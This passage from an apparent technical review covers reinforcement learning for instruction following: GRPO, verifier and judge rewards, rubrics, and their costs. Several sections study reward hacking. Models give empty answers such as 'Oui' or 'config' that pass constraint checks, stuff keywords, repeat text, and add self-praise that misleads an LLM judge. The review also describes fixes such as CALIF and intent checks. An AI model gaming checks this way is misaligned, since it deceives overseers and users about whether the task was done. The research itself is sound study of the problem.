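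Pyatkin's 2025 experiments complicate both positions. The team applied reinforcement learning with verifiers directly to the base model Llama 3.1 8B, without any example answers. It reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. Tülu 3, which is built on the same base model, scored less than half as much on IFBench after DPO. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers, so the base model must have been able to meet such constraints at least occasionally. SFT and DPO had left much of that ability unused. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model trained with reinforcement learning also had room to reason before answering.

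The two views are easiest to reconcile by separating the ability to answer a request from reliable compliance with its constraints. The ability to answer seems to be almost entirely in place before post-training, and training on a thousand examples, or even on a book of poems, can bring it out. Reliable compliance has to be trained, and how well it generalizes depends on how varied the training is.

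### What changes inside the model

Hewitt and colleagues also looked into why it is so easy to get a model to answer instructions. They compared the probability a model gave to the right answer to an instruction with the probability it gave to a good answer to a different instruction. The base Llama-2-7B gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model did so 77.4% of the time. The base model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave a higher probability to other continuations, such as a further instruction, than to either answer.

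If so, a crude change to the probabilities might be enough, and Hewitt's team wrote one by hand. At each step they multiplied the base model's probability for the next token w, given the text x so far, by a factor from a small set of rules:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

The first rule steadily raises the probability of ending the answer as the answer gets longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens. For example, it lowers those of "I" and "should", which base models tend to use to begin refusals. The third penalises repetition. None of the rules refers to the instruction, but together they raised the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rules don't make the model a good assistant, and none of them would limit an answer to three bullet points if the instruction asked for that.

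To study constraints, researchers have looked at activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They can record the activations for a prompt with and without "in at most 60 words" and take the difference. Activation steering adds this difference to the activations while the model answers a prompt that sets no limit. If the answers become shorter, the difference is a direction in the activations that represents the instruction and affects what the model writes. Pyatkin and colleagues list steering among the methods that have improved instruction following, citing 2024 work by Stolfo and colleagues. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so any ability it brings out was already in the model. In a finished assistant, that ability may have come from SFT and DPO, and only a test on base models could tell whether the direction came from pretraining.

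## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to satisfy constraints?

Reinforcement learning makes the better of a model's own answers more likely, so it only works if the model already succeeds sometimes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, checked this by giving Tülu 3's 8B SFT model 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant attempt was more than 20% higher than with a single attempt, so on many prompts the model could comply but did not do so reliably.

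### One update on the sky prompt

Most of these projects use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares them with one another. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the sky prompt, which asks for three bullet points in French and at most 60 words:

| Answer | Constraints met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
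| A: French, three bullet points, 48 words | 3 | 1 | +1.41 |
| B: French, three bullet points, 75 words | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C: English, three bullet points, 50 words | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| D: English, one paragraph, 55 words | 1 | 1/3 | −1.41 |

The reward is the share of constraints that an answer meets, the rule that Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) use in *MDP-GRPO*. It doesn't matter which constraint an answer breaks, so B and C score the same. GRPO then turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average:

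Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The mean here is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.236, so answer A gets (1 − 2/3) / 0.236, or about +1.41. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward for each prompt. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

Training now changes the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the four answers:

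min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the changed policy divided by its probability under the old one. Every ρ starts at 1. Making A more probable or D less probable increases the total. B and C have an advantage of zero, so they contribute nothing, although each meets two constraints. The clip function keeps steps small. If ε is 0.2, raising A's probability by more than 20% of its old value brings no further gain. The last term is the same penalty for drifting from the starting model as in RLHF, and some teams drop this penalty by setting β to zero.

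All the tokens in answer A share its advantage, so the update makes the French words and the stop after the third bullet point more probable, along with any adjectives A happens to contain. A single update can't separate what earned the reward from what was there by chance. Over thousands of prompts, though, the adjectives appear in good and bad answers alike and their effects mostly cancel, while stopping in time keeps appearing in the good ones. Unlike SFT, this training also includes bad answers, which contain mistakes the model itself tends to make.

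### When a group teaches nothing

If all four answers had met the same number of constraints, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. This happens on easy prompts and when the model makes the same mistake every time, such as writing 75 words in all four answers. Salmani-Zarchi's team found that groups of answers with equal scores are common early in training.

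Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem, because it hides how large the differences between scores are. On a prompt with 20 constraints, four answers that meet 20, 19, 19 and 18 of them get the same advantages as the answers in the table. One faulty check can then affect training as much as a real failure would. In an extreme case that Chang and colleagues work out for groups of 16, a single answer that scores above the other 15 gets an advantage of +3.75, whether it leads by 1.0 or by 0.1.

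Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues reduce the number of uniform groups by sampling answers at several levels of randomness. They also mix in a second advantage, which compares each reward with a fixed level of one half instead of the group's average:

δᵢ = 2√C · (rᵢ − 0.5), where C is the number of constraints

If all four answers to the sky prompt meet one constraint, each gets an advantage of −0.58, and if all four meet two, each gets +0.58. The model therefore always receives some training signal, but in the second case that signal encourages all four answers even though they may all break the same word limit. The full method, which also caps the size of the advantages, improved strict compliance by up to 5.0% over ordinary GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B.

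Larger projects tend to filter the prompts instead. Before its instruction-following round, Chang's team removed every prompt that the policy got right in at least seven of eight attempts. It also removed those that a stronger teacher model failed in all four attempts, since they may be impossible. In a later round on web search, where a noisy LLM judge gave the reward, the team dropped the division by the standard deviation. Over the run, the model scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions without the division, and between 49.7 and 58.7 with it.

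### Which prompts make compliance carry over?

In Tülu 3, RLVR added little to compliance, perhaps because its constraints came only from IFEval's 25 templates. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more training constraints, none in IFBench, for a recipe they call IF-RLVR. Some of the new constraints train basic skills, such as copying part of the prompt. The team took requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and added several constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. The reward adds up the constraints met instead of using the fraction met, but this makes no difference for a single prompt, because dividing the rewards by their standard deviation cancels the difference in scale.

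This training raised the IFEval score of the 8B Tülu 3 model, which had already been through DPO, from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. (The paper's introduction gives the final IFBench score as 45.9, but three of its tables give 44.6 and list 45.9 as the score of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so this report uses 44.6.) The largest gain was on IFBench's word constraints, from 7.0 to 48.1, while counting constraints improved only from 45.3 to 53.1. The training also made the answers themselves somewhat worse.

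Pyatkin's team then varied the training data to see what mattered:

- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. One plausible reason is that answers to a prompt with many constraints seldom all get the same score, so fewer groups go to waste.
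- **Range of values.** For a constraint such as "at most N sentences", the team trained on values of N from 20 to 40 and tested on values from 1 to 20. The model did consistently worse than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on exactly those values, and often better.
- **Missing categories.** Leaving out length constraints or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out constraints on upper and lower case, or on format, hardly changed it, and the model still reached 89.65.
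- **IFEval's own templates.** Adding more of them to the 29 new constraints raised the IFEval score but had less effect on IFBench.

The result on categories may reflect the starting model more than which skills transfer. Before this training, the model met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints but only 68.6% of its length constraints, so leaving out length gave up much more possible improvement. The experiment on ranges is better evidence that the learning is partly specific, because practising limits of 20 to 40 sentences does not fully teach a model to keep to a limit of five.

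Training on single-turn prompts improved multi-turn performance more than the reverse. After single-turn training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on the single-turn version of IFBench and 71.7 on the multi-turn version. After training on multi-turn prompts alone, it scored 34.7 and 68.6. Training on a mixture produced the highest scores on both, 54.8 and 72.9.

### GRPO and DPO on the same prompts

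Pyatkin's team tested what reinforcement learning adds to DPO on verifier-sorted pairs by training the 8B Tülu 3 model with both methods on the same prompts and checks.

| Starting model | Trained with | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO did better than DPO from both starting points, by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but only by 1 to 3 on IFBench. The comparison varied the training data as well as the algorithm, because DPO learned from answers that five other models had written, while GRPO learned from the model's own. Those five models also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, which made useful preference pairs scarce.

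Even GRPO's best IFBench score in this comparison, 30.6, is far below the full recipe's 44.6. For unfamiliar constraints, the choice of prompts and settings therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between DPO and GRPO.

Training from a base model gave higher IFBench scores than training from a finished assistant, with 53.7 against 45.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 46.6 against 44.6 for OLMo 2. As with Llama 3.1, the models trained from a base could reason before answering, which may explain the difference.

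### Constraints that no program can check

If the sky prompt also asks for an explanation "for a ten-year-old", part of the reward has to come from an LLM judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses one formula for rewards from judges and verifiers. A rubric reward is a weighted combination of scores on several criteria, and a verifier's reward is the special case with one criterion that a program can test.

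Peng and colleagues use code to check what they call hard constraints (length, format and keywords) and QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before judging, to check all the others, the soft constraints. An answer gets one score of 0 or 1 for meeting all the hard constraints and another for meeting all the soft ones, and the reward is the average of the two. Three short French bullet points full of terms like "diffusion de Rayleigh" would score 1 from the code and 0 from QwQ-32B, for a reward of 0.5.

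The team chose this division after testing code and QwQ on pairs of answers in which one answer broke a constraint. When the pairs differed on a hard constraint, code picked the better answer in 60.6% of them and QwQ in 31.5%. QwQ did better on soft constraints, with 48.1% to code's 13.2%. It was particularly poor at checking keywords and lengths.

Peng's team used back-translation to make 22,000 training prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. GRPO with the combined reward raised the strict IFEval score of Tülu 3's 8B SFT model from 68.4 to 84.5. The score was 81.7 when the judge checked every constraint and 74.7 when only the hard constraints counted. Replacing QwQ as the judge with Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice as large but doesn't reason first, lowered the score to 76.9.

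Peng and colleagues conclude that a reward based on code alone is a poor choice for instruction following, but about 78% of the constraints in their data were soft, so the code-only reward left most of them unchecked. Pyatkin's recipe used only code and did very well on constraints that code can check. Peng's combined reward also generalized less well than its IFEval results suggest. When Hong and colleagues tested Peng's model on IFBench, it scored 23.5, barely above the 22.1 of the SFT model it started from. Its training prompts contained only five types of constraint, which is probably too few.

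### Checklists and rubrics

A judge deciding whether an answer meets "all soft constraints" must first work out what they are. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) write the criteria down beforehand as yes-or-no questions. For each of 130,000 real user messages, four small models of different sizes produce answers, and a large model then lists the ways an answer could fail and gives each a weight. These checklists led to a strict IFEval score of 72.6, compared with 69.5 for checklists that the large model wrote from the prompt alone.

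One example shows why a checklist helps. A user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. One answer is correct and another is a jumble of words in several languages. A judge without a checklist gave both answers 100 out of 100, and so did a program that checked whether the text was in Spanish. With a checklist that also covered the translation's accuracy and completeness, the judge gave the correct answer 95.2 and the jumble 0.

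Despite its name, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback trains the model with DPO. The model generates two answers to each prompt, the one with the higher checklist score is preferred, and DPO uses the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strict IFEval score barely changed, from 72.5 to 72.6. On FollowBench, which includes soft constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training on pairs chosen by Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered both scores below the original model's, to 68.0 and 69.5%. But it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval much more than the checklist did, which fits the idea that training with reward models mostly improves general appeal.

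More recent rubric rewards add a score for the answer as a whole, because an answer can meet each criterion and still read badly. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine three scores between 0 and 1:

R = (rubric score + code score + α · overall score) / (2 + α)

GPT-5 writes the rubric before training starts, so all answers to a prompt are judged by the same criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Suppose an answer to the longer sky prompt passes all the programs and scores 0.75 on the rubric and 0.8 overall. With α = 1, its reward is 0.85. Weng's team lowers α as training goes on. Across four models, IFEval scores rose by 2.1 to 12.1 points and IFBench scores by 3.4 to 7.9.

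People can also write the rubrics. He et al. used expert-written rubrics to train one model that generates rubrics and another that applies them. Reinforcement learning with these two models raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points.

At the other extreme, *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside judge. One copy of a model learns to write instructions that a second copy fails to follow, the second copy learns to follow them, and a frozen version of the second copy does the grading. Three rounds raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 73.9 to 78.6, compared with 75.9 when the difficulty of the instructions stayed fixed. A model can evidently improve when its judge is no better than it is, but the gain was small.

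### What a judge costs

Judges need much more compute than verifiers, which need almost none. In Peng's setup, QwQ ran on its own eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds to grade the 512 answers in a batch, which was about 80% of the training time. The team therefore trained a 7B model on 130,000 of QwQ's judgments. This smaller judge took 120 seconds per batch on a single GPU, but the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the policy trained with QwQ.

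Viswanathan's team averaged 25 scores from the judge for each checklist item. Grading took 92 hours on eight GPUs, while training took three hours. With three scores per item, grading time fell to 32 hours and IFEval results stayed about the same, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

| Work | Source of the reward | Starting model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Code | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
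| Peng and colleagues | Code and a reasoning judge | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 68.4 → 84.5 | 22.1 → 23.5 |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Checklists, with code where possible | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.5 → 72.6 | – |
| Weng and colleagues | Rubric, code and overall score | Qwen3-4B | 83.4 → 86.5 | 29.4 → 35.9 |
| Ren and colleagues | The model itself | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 → 78.6 | – |

The rows mix strict and loose scoring and use different starting models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that, for constraints a program can check, training directly on varied checking programs takes the fewest resources and is one of the strongest methods. The argument for using judges is that they can assess the other things users ask for, which neither benchmark measures.

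A judge's preferences also become part of the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the answer's real quality, the judge's biases (such as favoring long answers) and random noise. Training can raise the score through the biases alone. In Peng's experiments, the reward rose fastest when it came only from the judge, but the resulting models were worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that He's team saw models add long evaluations of their own work to their answers, which misled the judge. The team responded by adding criteria against such tricks. Viswanathan's early models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the team added an item to every checklist asking whether the response addresses the request directly and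 without irrelevant material.

### Leaving out optional criteria

Rufus-Air, the Amazon recipe from 2026, uses both code and a judge to check responses in one round of training. Chang and colleagues made 14,000 single-turn prompts, each with two to six constraints that a Python function can check. They also made 13,000 conversations, averaging about six turns, in which a teacher model plays a user who tries to make the assistant fail, for example by changing earlier requirements or adding distractions. Some conversations begin with a system message that the user later challenges. Code checks the criteria it can, and the judge checks the rest, such as whether a recipe suggestion respects an allergy the user mentioned several turns earlier.

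An answer gets a positive reward only if it meets every criterion. On the sky prompt, the four rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages about +1.73 for answer A and −0.58 for each of the others. As in prompt-level accuracy, the 75-word French answer now counts as no better than the English paragraph. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from a prompt if no answer meets every criterion, so filtering prompts is essential to this recipe.

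The criteria include only what an answer must do. When the team also listed things that would be nice to have, bringing the total to about ten criteria per prompt, the model began to write long, repetitive answers to cover as many of them as possible. With only the necessary criteria, the average response shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 during training. Extra material earned no reward and sometimes broke a constraint.

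The round lasted 90 steps of 256 prompts, which is less than one pass through the data. Besides the 14-point gain on IFBench, it raised the score on AdvancedIF from 45.5 to 62.9 and on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, from 31.1 to 55.8. The gains were smaller when the round started from the SFT model rather than from one already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Chang and colleagues think a model has to reason about a complex set of constraints before it can meet them.

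### Training soft and hard constraints separately

STAIF first teaches the soft constraints, using the preference training with several rejected answers that Hong and colleagues used. It then teaches the hard constraints with GRPO, where the reward is the share of constraints satisfied, as in the sky example. A language model wrote the checking programs, and about 96% of the final programs were correct.

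Training Tülu 3's 8B SFT model with GRPO alone brought its strict IFBench score to 42.2, compared with 35.0 for the preference stage alone. The two together brought it to 50.3. The IFEval score rose from 68.3 to 90.4. The gain was smaller on CFBench, which covers a broader range of constraints, where the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint rose from 29% to 35%.

Some of this improvement comes from using both methods. To isolate the effect of separating the constraints, Hong's team also ran DPO and then GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both kinds of constraint in both stages. That gave 84.5 on IFEval and 41.1 on IFBench, compared with 87.0 and 44.2 when each stage had its own kind. An advantage of about three points in single runs is only modest evidence for separate stages. Rufus-Air was trained on both kinds together and still made large gains, although it started from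 a much larger and stronger model.

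## Does training on checkable constraints make the answers worse?

Suppose a model answers the sky prompt with three bullet points that each read "Oui". The answer passes all three verifiers because it is in French, has three bullet points and is well under 60 words, but it explains nothing. If the other answers in its GRPO group are a good French answer, the 75-word French answer and the English paragraph, the rewards are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the advantages are about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training then reinforces "Oui" as strongly as the good French answer and discourages the 75-word answer, which is helpful but 15 words too long.

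*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes such checks as one-sided because failing one is good evidence that an answer is bad, but passing them all doesn't show that it is good. Short answers with little content are also the least likely to fail, because they stay within word limits and leave little room for other mistakes. A model that increasingly gives such answers is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted.

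### Tülu 3 after IF-RLVR

Pyatkin and colleagues found this problem in their own model. The IF-RLVR run that brought the 8B Tülu 3 model to 92.2 on IFEval also lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. Most AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary requests with no checkable constraint, so answers to unconstrained prompts got worse too. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points.

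In an extreme case, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model repeatedly wrote "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold and never addressed the pricing question.

The team's remedy was to add a preference reward. If V is the verifier reward and S is the score from a general reward model, the new reward F is

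F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7
F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
F = V, if V ≤ 0

The reward model's average score is about 7. With one point per constraint, "Oui" earns 2.5 on the sky prompt and a good answer earns 4. The 75-word answer earns 3 if the reward model rates it highly, so it now beats "Oui". But a good rating is then also worth more than meeting a constraint.

The new model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to where it started, and 86.1 on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues consider this a good balance. On IFBench, however, it reached only 30, compared with 44.6 for verifiers alone, so it kept less than a quarter of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. Part of that loss may be because this run used 8 answers per prompt instead of 16.

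### Compliance against quality in newer models

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used programs to measure how well IFBench answers satisfied their constraints. They also had three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request, setting the constraint aside. Among frontier models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower quality ratings. All of them could answer the requests well without a constraint, but adding one lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that complied most often.

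DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 when the request had no added constraint. When the model also had to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." That answer scored 2.00, although IFBench counts it as a full success.

A comparison between developers can't show that training on verifiers caused the pattern. Yoon's team compared three pairs of checkpoints within one model family, OLMo 3, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training. In all three pairs, the checkpoint after RLVR satisfied more constraints than the one after DPO but gave worse answers. The RLVR stage also trained the models on other tasks, so the constraints may not be the only cause.

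The team therefore ran IF-RLVR itself in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the 8B Tülu 3 model after DPO. The training set held 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average quality, now rated only by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every setting. Constraints on individual words produced the largest gains in satisfaction and the largest losses in quality, and answers to prompts with these constraints became much shorter. One trained model answered "config" when asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times.

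### Rewarding answers that fit the request

Yoon and colleagues derive a remedy from Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. The best answer is the one with the highest probability given both x and c:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it drops out. Taking logarithms, the best answer maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

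The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraints, and IF-RLVR approximates it with verifiers. The second measures how plausible the answer is as a response to the request alone, and IF-RLVR leaves it out. "Oui" scores perfectly on the first term but badly on the second, because hardly anyone explains the colour of the sky with that one word.

The team estimated the second term with the frozen copy of the model that GRPO already keeps for its penalty. Given only the request, this copy assigns a probability to each token of an answer, and ℓ(y) is the average log-probability of those tokens. When the team directly rewarded a high ℓ(y), a new form of hacking appeared, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Qwen3-1.7B's answers became full of repeated phrases, their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

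The final method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), therefore rewards a range of values. Before training, the model writes one answer to the full prompt and another to the request alone. The bounds ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the values of ℓ for these two answers. If v is the share of constraints met, the reward is

v, if ℓ(y) < ℓ₀
v + 0.1, if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ(y) ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0
0, if ℓ(y) > ℓ₁

An answer below the range fits the request less well than the model's constrained answer did before training, so it gets no bonus. An answer above the range is more predictable than the model's natural answer, which suggests repetition, so it loses the whole reward. The lower bound also accounts for how the constraint changes an answer's likelihood. A French answer is less likely than an English one when nobody has asked for French, but ℓ₀ already reflects this if the model's earlier answer to the full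 sky prompt was in French.

If every answer in a group passes all the checks, a bonus of 0.1 can affect training as much as a constraint worth 1/3. The bonus is then the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to a full-sized advantage.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting level. Constraint satisfaction rose by 7.66 points, less than the 17.95 points gained with IF-RLVR. Both bounds were necessary in tests on Qwen3-1.7B, where quality fell to 2.16 without the lower bound and to 3.51 without the upper one. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well than the bounds. When it was strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, it raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2 to 23.0, while CALIF reached 28.8 with a quality of 4.01.

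The benefit also extended to criteria that programs can't check. On three rubric-based benchmarks, CALIF improved 40 of 45 scores over the starting models, and IF-RLVR improved 14. Still, 4.59 out of 10 is not a high rating. The bounds come from the model's own earlier answers, so the method can protect a model's existing quality but does little to encourage better explanations.

### Checking intent with a judge

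A more direct way to stop a model from ignoring the request is to have a judge check whether the model answered it. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>. A model can pass the format check by returning the literal text "<<title>>". In their intent check, an LLM judge works out what the user wants and decides whether the answer provides it. The reward is 1 only if the answer passes this check and all the others, so "Oui" would get 0.

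To measure hacking, Guo's team wrote trap prompts that were not used in training, and used programs to search the answers for known tricks, such as copied placeholders, empty list items and repeated words. When scripts supplied the whole reward, the share of trap prompts on which the model hacked reached 65.7%. In the main comparison, the intent check cut this rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high rate of hacking, so a good IFEval score doesn't rule out hacking.

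Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with rewards in which answers got the 0.1 bonus based on a judge's rating. The judge was either the starting model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| What decides the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints satisfied | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints satisfied | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood range (CALIF) | 29.8 | 5.23 | 43.3 | 4.95 |
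| Starting model as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Larger model as judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 41.0 | 5.32 |

CALIF gave the best compliance. The larger judge gave the best quality, as expected, since the training judge used the same instructions as the evaluation judge. CALIF takes less compute because it needs no judge and adds at most one pass through the frozen model per answer. But little can be concluded about Guo's method from this comparison, because a judge that only awards a bonus still leaves "Oui" with a reward of 1, whereas an intent check removes the whole reward.

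Judge models have weaknesses too. Models' self-praise misled the judge used by He and colleagues, but training it on expert ratings made it harder to mislead and raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728, where the maximum is 1. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Precision over Diversity* that Qwen3-32B identified only 21% of the answers that broke soft constraints when it judged all the constraints together, and 55% when it judged them one at a time. Detailed criteria don't remove the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, even strong judges with a rubric favoured answers that judges without one rated worse overall.

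Developers can also train for compliance and quality separately and combine the results. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes training three copies of one model, for general quality, instruction following and tool use, and then merging their parameters. The instruction-following copy raised the score on a Russian version of IFEval from 0.787 to 0.827. Its quality score fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on the company's own requests but rose on a public Russian benchmark. The merged model scored 69.6 for quality on the company's requests, but its IFEval score was 0.799, so it lost much of the gain in compliance.

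### Did the user ask for a worse answer?

Some constraints are hard to reconcile with the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not repeat a word. A user who insists on that rule has in effect asked for a poor recipe, and a judge who ignores the rule when rating the recipe will mark it down unfairly. Yoon's judges were told to reward depth, which a 60-word limit partly rules out.

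This objection can explain only part of the decline. IF-RLVR lowered quality by 1.26 points even on prompts where the answer had passed the checks before training. The model had already met those constraints with a better answer, so the constraints can't have forced it to write a worse one. Quality fell by 2.05 points where training turned a failure into a pass, and some of that may reflect a real conflict between the constraint and the request. Under CALIF, the loss on prompts of this second kind was only 0.28 points, but CALIF turned fewer failures into passes, and those were probably the prompts where the constraint was easiest to reconcile with the request.

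Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested constraints that did not conflict with a correct answer. For each mathematics, question-answering or coding problem that a model had solved, they turned features of its correct answer, such as the length or the method, into five constraints, then had the model try the problem again with those constraints attached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the problems on average, and most models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%.

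Those figures overstate the harm, because a model that samples its answers can fail a problem on the second try even without constraints. A better baseline is the team's control on mathematics, which lengthened the problem to match the constrained prompt but added no constraints. Six models solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of these longer versions, and adding the constraints lowered their scores by a further 3 to 8 points. Conflicts between the constraints and the request can't explain this modest loss.

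The choice of training constraints may matter as well. Zeng's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on constraints that code can check, and its score on FollowBench, which includes soft constraints, rose from 61.4 to 69.0. Training on both kinds gave 69.1. In Yoon's experiments, IF-RLVR lowered Tülu 3's score on the same benchmark from 65.3 to 58.9. The two studies used different models and scoring, but they also got their constraints from different sources. Zeng's prompts came from Peng's back-translated data, in which an existing answer already met each constraint, while Yoon's combined requests with constraints drawn from a list. Training on constraints that don't suit the request could teach a model to neglect the request. Neither team tested this, though it would be easy to train the same model on each dataset and compare the results.

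### How much depends on the judges?

Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings, and LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. IF-RLVR cut Qwen3-1.7B's average answer from 485 tokens to 152, so some of the measured decline may reflect length alone. Length is unlikely to explain most of the decline, since AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length and also showed a large drop. Guo's traps don't use a judge, but they catch only tricks that somebody anticipated.

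Mathematical ability can also be tested without a judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models with IF-RLVR and gave them up to 32 attempts at each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. As training went on, the number of problems the models solved in at least one attempt fell. The models had stopped working step by step and begun to state an answer immediately, and "Answer" became their most probable first word. When the researchers forced the trained models to open with step-by-step work, the number of solved problems rose again. This suggests that the training had mostly changed how the models began an answer, and that they kept much of their ability to solve the problems.

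Wei's team also tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with constraints attached, and counted the answers that were both correct and compliant. That share rose from 9.4% before IF-RLVR to 14.8% after it. Compliance alone rose much more, from 25.0% to 43.1%, while correctness rose only from 35.9% to 37.7%. On a second benchmark, where the constraints apply to the reasoning instead of the whole answer, correctness fell from 46.7% to 43.8%, but the share that met both conditions still rose from 10.9% to 17.1%. The trained model was therefore better for a user who needs both, although most of its compliant answers were wrong.

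## Why does compliance weaken with more constraints, longer conversations and longer reasoning?

A model that meets any single constraint 95% of the time seems reliable. But a user who sets ten constraints usually needs all of them, and if failures are independent, the model meets all ten in only about 60% of its answers. For k constraints that the model meets with probability p each,

P(all k met) = pᵏ

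| Success rate on each constraint | 3 constraints | 10 constraints | 80 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 0% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 2% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 45% |

A model would need to satisfy each of the ten constraints about 99.5% of the time to meet them all in 95% of its answers. Real constraints also differ in difficulty, and one hard constraint can make an otherwise easy set hard to satisfy. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas and included required keywords 98% of the time, but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time. Multiplying these rates suggests that it would satisfy all three constraints about 72% of the time.

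### How well the arithmetic fits

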